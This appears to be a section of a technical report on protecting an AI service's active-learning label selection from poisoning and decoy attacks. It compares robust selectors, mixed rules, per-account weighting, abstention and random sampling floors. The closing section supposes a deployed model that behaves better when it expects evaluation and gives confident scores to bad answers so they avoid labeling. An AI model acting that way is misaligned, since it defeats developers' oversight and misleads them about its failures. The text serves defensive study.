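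3. At the end, make a prediction only where all the remaining classifiers agree.

If the attacker stays within the limit and one of the classifiers is exactly right, the method never discards that classifier, so the method is correct whenever it makes a prediction instead of abstaining.

In the purchasing example, a selector without protection needs about 16 labels from 3,700 purchases. To tolerate five false labels, it has to query every purchase that is among the six closest to the cutoff so far on its side. This takes about 80 labels, even if nobody attacks. The protected selector also makes no prediction for a wider range of amounts around the cutoff.

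In general, the number of labels is about θηm + θd, ignoring constants and logarithms, where θ is the disagreement coefficient, η the fraction of interactions that are corrupted, m the number of interactions, and d the VC dimension. If θ = 2 and the imaginary service handles 100,000 interactions a day, protecting against 250 corrupted ones (η = 0.25%) makes the first term alone 500, which is the service's whole daily label budget.

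### Mixing selection rules

A defense that takes fewer resources is to switch between selection rules at random. In *Adversarial Learning*, Miller, Hu and colleagues (2017) tested this with linear classifiers on artificial data and on images of handwritten fives and sixes. In each round, an attacker who had all the learner's information added one example that the current classifier classified with low confidence but that would do little to improve it. The learner then selected one example to label.

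On the digits, plain uncertainty sampling was the best rule without the attack and the worst with it, because it picked the attacker's example every time. Random selection held up well against the attack but did poorly without it. The mixed rules usually did well in both cases. With probability p, they picked the example with the highest *expected utility*, an estimate of how much a label would improve the classifier's predictions, and otherwise they used uncertainty sampling. Values of p from 25% to 75% gave similar results without the attack, but 75% was best with it. Expected utility alone learned quickly at first but settled on a worse classifier.

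On the artificial data, the attack only delayed learning. After about 15 queries, the boundary was close to correct, and the attacker's borderline examples may even have helped refine it.

Miller and colleagues found almost no loss of accuracy from mixing. But expected utility takes too much computing for a language model, for the same reason as expected error reduction, so a service would need a different second rule, such as a novelty score. In their experiment, the labels came from a classifier instead of people. Some of the attacker's images were a five and a six on top of each other, and a person might have refused to label them. An "unclear" option on the labeling form would keep some such examples out of the training data, but labelers would still lose time on them.

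Splitting labels between two selectors can mean finding fewer bad interactions on ordinary days, depending on how good the second selector is. Suppose the imaginary service divides its 400 labels for flagged interactions equally between its usual selector and a second one that flags 1,000 interactions, 75 of them bad. On an ordinary day, the service finds 30 + 15 = 45 bad interactions instead of 60, ignoring overlap. If 5,000 decoys fool only the usual selector, it finds 5 + 15 = 20 instead of 10. With these numbers, splitting the labels finds more bad interactions overall only if attacks occur on more than 60% of days. If the second selector were as good as the first, the service would still find 60 on ordinary days and would find 35 under attack.

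### Limits per user

Decoys are easier to contain if they come from a few accounts. One option is the square-root weighting that OpenAI's moderation team used for texts with shared metadata. Suppose all 5,000 decoys come from one account and each of the 1,000 genuine flagged interactions comes from a different one. The attacker's account gets a weight of √5,000 ≈ 71, against a total of 1,000 for the others. About 26 of the 400 labels go to decoys, and the rest turn up 56 bad interactions, compared with 10 without the weighting.

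If the attacker divides the decoys among 100 accounts, the number falls to about 35. With 5,000 accounts, the weighting has no effect. The defense therefore depends on how well the service can stop people from creating accounts in bulk.

Such limits also mean that fewer interactions from legitimate heavy users are labeled. A hospital might send thousands of requests through one account, and a failure that affected only that hospital would take longer to find. Developers would also have to account for the limits in the selection probabilities they record.

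### Abstaining

An assistant can also decline to answer when an input looks suspicious. In *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) analyze a stream of random inputs to which an attacker can add any number of correctly labeled inputs. The learner's error is the number of wrong predictions plus the number of times it abstains on ordinary inputs; abstentions on the attacker's inputs don't count.

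An attacker can force a learner that must always answer to make an unlimited number of mistakes, even in the purchasing example with its single cutoff. Allowing the learner to abstain puts an upper limit on its error that doesn't depend on how many inputs the attacker adds. For a single cutoff and 100,000 inputs, ignoring constants, the limit is about 12 if the learner knows how ordinary inputs are distributed and about 1,070 if it doesn't.

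This defense doesn't reduce labeling by itself, because the learner in the basic setting receives the true label after every input. According to Goel and colleagues, the method for a known distribution can also work with limited access to labels. The assumption that abstaining carries no penalty may also fail. If the assistant abstains by passing the conversation to a person, an attacker can overload that person, much as decoys overload the labelers.

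### Why unpredictability helps

Per-user limits reduce how much one person can send, and abstention reduces the harm from a bad input. The other defenses mostly rely on making the selector's choices harder to predict. An attacker who can calculate exactly which interactions will get labels can send inputs that will be labeled or inputs that won't. If the choice also depends on a random draw, or on a model the attacker can't see, the attacker has to send more inputs because many will fail.

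Balcan and colleagues show the difference in theory. An attacker who knows which examples the learner will query can corrupt exactly those, so the first ηm queries may all return false information. The number of labels therefore has to grow with m. If the attacker must corrupt the data without knowing the learner's random choices, another method needs only about

$$\theta\, d\, \frac{(\eta + \varepsilon)^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

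labels, up to logarithms, where ε is the extra error the developers will accept. When ε equals η, this is 4θd, however large the pool is. The advantage appears only in large pools. For the smallest pool that gives the desired accuracy, both methods need about the same number of labels.

The image experiments of Zhi and colleagues fit this explanation, since the attack failed when the attacker didn't know the exact model. Retraining also seems to have helped against the attack. With the margin selector, 32% of the altered images got labels in the first round and only about 3% more did over the next nine rounds. The researchers attribute this drop to changes in the model's decision boundary. They suggest choosing at random among several selection rules but didn't test this.

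Random selection gives up part of the savings from active learning. If a service labels a share ρ of its traffic and chooses a share λ of those labels at random, every interaction has a selection probability of at least about λρ. With ρ = 0.5% and λ = 20%, this minimum is about 1 in 1,000, roughly the floor that the imaginary service already uses. With that floor, the service misses 15 of the 75 bad interactions it could otherwise find each day. Doubling the floor would make it miss about 15 more, but would raise the daily chance of catching one of the 50 hidden failures from 5% to about 10%. Raising the floor as far as possible would make all labeling random, which is also the best strategy for the hardest sequences in learning theory.

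A random floor does nothing against decoys, however, so a service that faces both threats also needs account limits or a second selection rule.

### When the model itself is misleading

The deployed model can also mislead the selector, because it writes half of each conversation and often supplies the uncertainty score. Suppose a model behaves well when it expects someone to judge its answer and less well otherwise. If the selector favors interactions that look like tests, labelers will mostly see good behavior. The model may also be quite certain about its bad answers in the other interactions, which gives them low uncertainty scores. A low score from such a model is therefore weak evidence that an interaction is fine, since it comes from the model that the labels are meant to check.

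A model could mislead the selector without planning to. For example, a bad answer might appear in a hesitant version and a confident one. The selector flags the hesitant version, which has a 40% chance of getting a label, while the confident version has a 1 in 990 chance. Each occurrence of the hesitant version is about 400 times as likely to get a corrective label, so retraining would tend to remove it first and leave the confident version in place. The developers would see fewer uncertain failures and might conclude that the assistant had improved.

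Labeling a minimum share of interactions at random avoids the problem only if the model can't tell which interactions will be labeled. The service should draw the random sample after the model has answered and give the labeler the original answer. If it generates new answers in a separate labeling environment, the model may recognize the difference and behave better there. For an agent, the selector can also use records that the model doesn't write, such as which files changed or where money went. A separate model can supply the uncertainty score, though both models may miss some of the same problems.
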